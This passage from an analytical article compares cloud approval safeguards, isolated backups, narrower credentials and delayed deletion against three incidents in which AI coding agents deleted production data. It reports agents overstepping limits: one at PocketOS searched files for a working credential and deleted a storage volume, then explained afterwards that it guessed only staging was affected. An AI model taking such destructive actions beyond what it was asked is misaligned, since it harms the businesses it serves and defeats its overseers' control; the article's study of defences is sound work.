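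Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated May 1, announced that volume deletions through the API could be undone for 48 hours as well. Railway also delays deleting the backups. In August, its database instructions still warned that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, so they may not be available to a customer who misses the 48 hours. Railway has not added a requirement that a second person approve deletions. Railway's *Guardrails*, which describes the rules a workspace administrator can impose, listed three policies in July, and none concerned deletion.

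### Testing the three services

PocketOS was not a customer of AWS, Azure or Google Cloud, and DataTalks.Club used only AWS, so most of this test requires supposing that a system ran on a different platform. The table also assumes that each service was set up sensibly before the incident.

| Service | Cost Explorer | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS vote | No effect | No effect | No effect |
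| Azure Resource Guard | No effect | Keeps the backups, loses the live database | Keeps the backups, loses the live database |
| Approved temporary role | Depends on what the engineer asks for | Probably fails, unless the role is very narrow | Probably stops the deletion |

AWS's service would not have required a vote on any of these deletions, however it was configured, because none of them is on its short list of protected operations. AWS's own engineers therefore could not have used it to protect Cost Explorer.

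AWS Backup's approval vote is meant for a company that has lost control of its account, and Grigorev still had control of his. A copy of the database in a logically air-gapped vault would probably have survived `terraform destroy` because the vault is isolated, and he could have restored it that night without asking an approval team. He would also have needed three approvers to form a team, which is a lot for a small business.

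**Resource Guard** would have helped in two of the cases, but only with recovery after the live system was damaged. Suppose DataTalks.Club had kept its database on Azure, with backups in a vault linked to a guard. The agent could still have deleted the database, because the guard covers only backups. But the agent would have failed to delete the backups because it had no role on the guard, and Grigorev could have started restoring within minutes instead of waiting for a support engineer to find a hidden snapshot.

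This result holds only if the company keeps the backups in the linked vault, leaves protection on for deleting them, and gives the guard to someone whose credentials the agent cannot reach. The last condition matters most for PocketOS, where the agent searched files for a credential that worked. If the guard owner's token had been on the same machine, the agent might have found that too. A founder who works alone can use a second account for the guard if its password or token is stored somewhere else.

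Cost Explorer is different because neither account mentions lost backups. The harm was the outage, which a guard on a backup vault cannot prevent.

**An approved temporary role** gives three different answers, and they depend mainly on whether a person wanted the deletion.

The agent's call at PocketOS would have failed if the domain token had carried permission only for domains and deletion had required a grant with approval. The agent, or Crane, would then have had to ask a colleague during a routine job for permission to delete a storage volume, and most colleagues would at least have asked why.

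Even so, the request could have misled the approvers. When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it replied that it had guessed only staging would be affected. That explanation came after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent made the call, but a request based on the same guess would have described the volume as test data. To catch the error, an approver would have had to look up which service was using the volume.

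Grigorev would have asked for a deletion role to remove some duplicates he had created by accident. The request would have been honest and reasonable, so a colleague would have had good reason to approve it. But the role would also have covered the production database. To prevent the loss, the approver would have had to limit the role to the duplicates or insist on seeing Terraform's deletion plan. The plan would have listed the production database, and even someone who knew little about the platform might have asked why it was there.

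His mistake would be hard to catch with any form of access approval. The requester was honest, the purpose was legitimate and the agent's output described what it was about to do. Only the target was wrong, and a request for a role wouldn't have named it. A vote on the deletion itself, with the database named in the request, would have been more likely to prevent the mistake, but none of the three services offers one for databases.

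Whether multi-party approval would have stopped the Cost Explorer deletion depends on how the engineer would have worded the request. "Kiro wants to delete and recreate the environment" might have alarmed a colleague, but "I need production access to fix a fault" probably would not have, and Kiro would have inherited whatever access the engineer received. It is also unclear whether Amazon's new rule would have stopped the deletion. The company calls it peer review "for production access", which suggests that the reviewer approves the access and may never see the change.

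### Controls that need no approver

Of the three, only Amazon responded by involving a second person. Grigorev and Railway mostly chose other safeguards, which was reasonable in their cases.

| Control | Cost Explorer | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower credentials | Prevents the deletion, on Amazon's account of the cause | Prevents it, if the agent can delete only the new resources | Prevents it |
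| Isolated backups | Do not prevent the outage | Allow recovery the same night | Allow recovery without the provider's help |
| Delayed deletion | Might shorten the outage | Saves the database, but not necessarily the rest of the platform | Saves the data |

Narrower credentials would have helped most, because they would have stopped all three deletions before any data was at risk. They are also the hardest to get right in advance, because people tend to discover excess permissions only when something uses them. Crane believed his token was harmless, and Amazon says its engineer's permissions were broader than expected.

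Crane stresses that he was using what he considered the best model on sale, with explicit safety rules. The agent still deleted the volume, so a better model is not a substitute for these controls.

Crane wants platforms to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name would do little, since an agent that can find a volume's identifier can usually find its name. A message to a phone is better, as long as the agent cannot read it. It still doesn't require a second person, but asking Crane would have been enough at PocketOS, because he had never requested the deletion.

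Isolated backups work whatever the reason for the deletion. PocketOS lost its recent backups because Railway stored them with the volume they backed up. According to Google Cloud's *About backups*, its NetApp Volumes storage service keeps backups separate from the volume, so a customer can restore them to a new one. If PocketOS had made daily backups this way, it would have lost at most a day of reservations instead of the three months that were missing on Saturday morning.

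That leaves delayed deletion, which suits a mistake that someone notices quickly. Crane was in touch with Railway within ten minutes, and Grigorev saw that his platform was down soon after the command finished. Either could have undone the deletion well within 48 hours. The delay also barely disrupts normal use, because nobody has to wait for a colleague's approval before deleting something obsolete.

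A delayed deletion protects data only if somebody notices and reacts before the time runs out, whereas an unanswered approval request leaves the data in place. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday afternoon. Rental companies with customers at the counter on Saturday morning were bound to notice in time. A company that lost an old archive or rarely opened backups might not have noticed until Monday.
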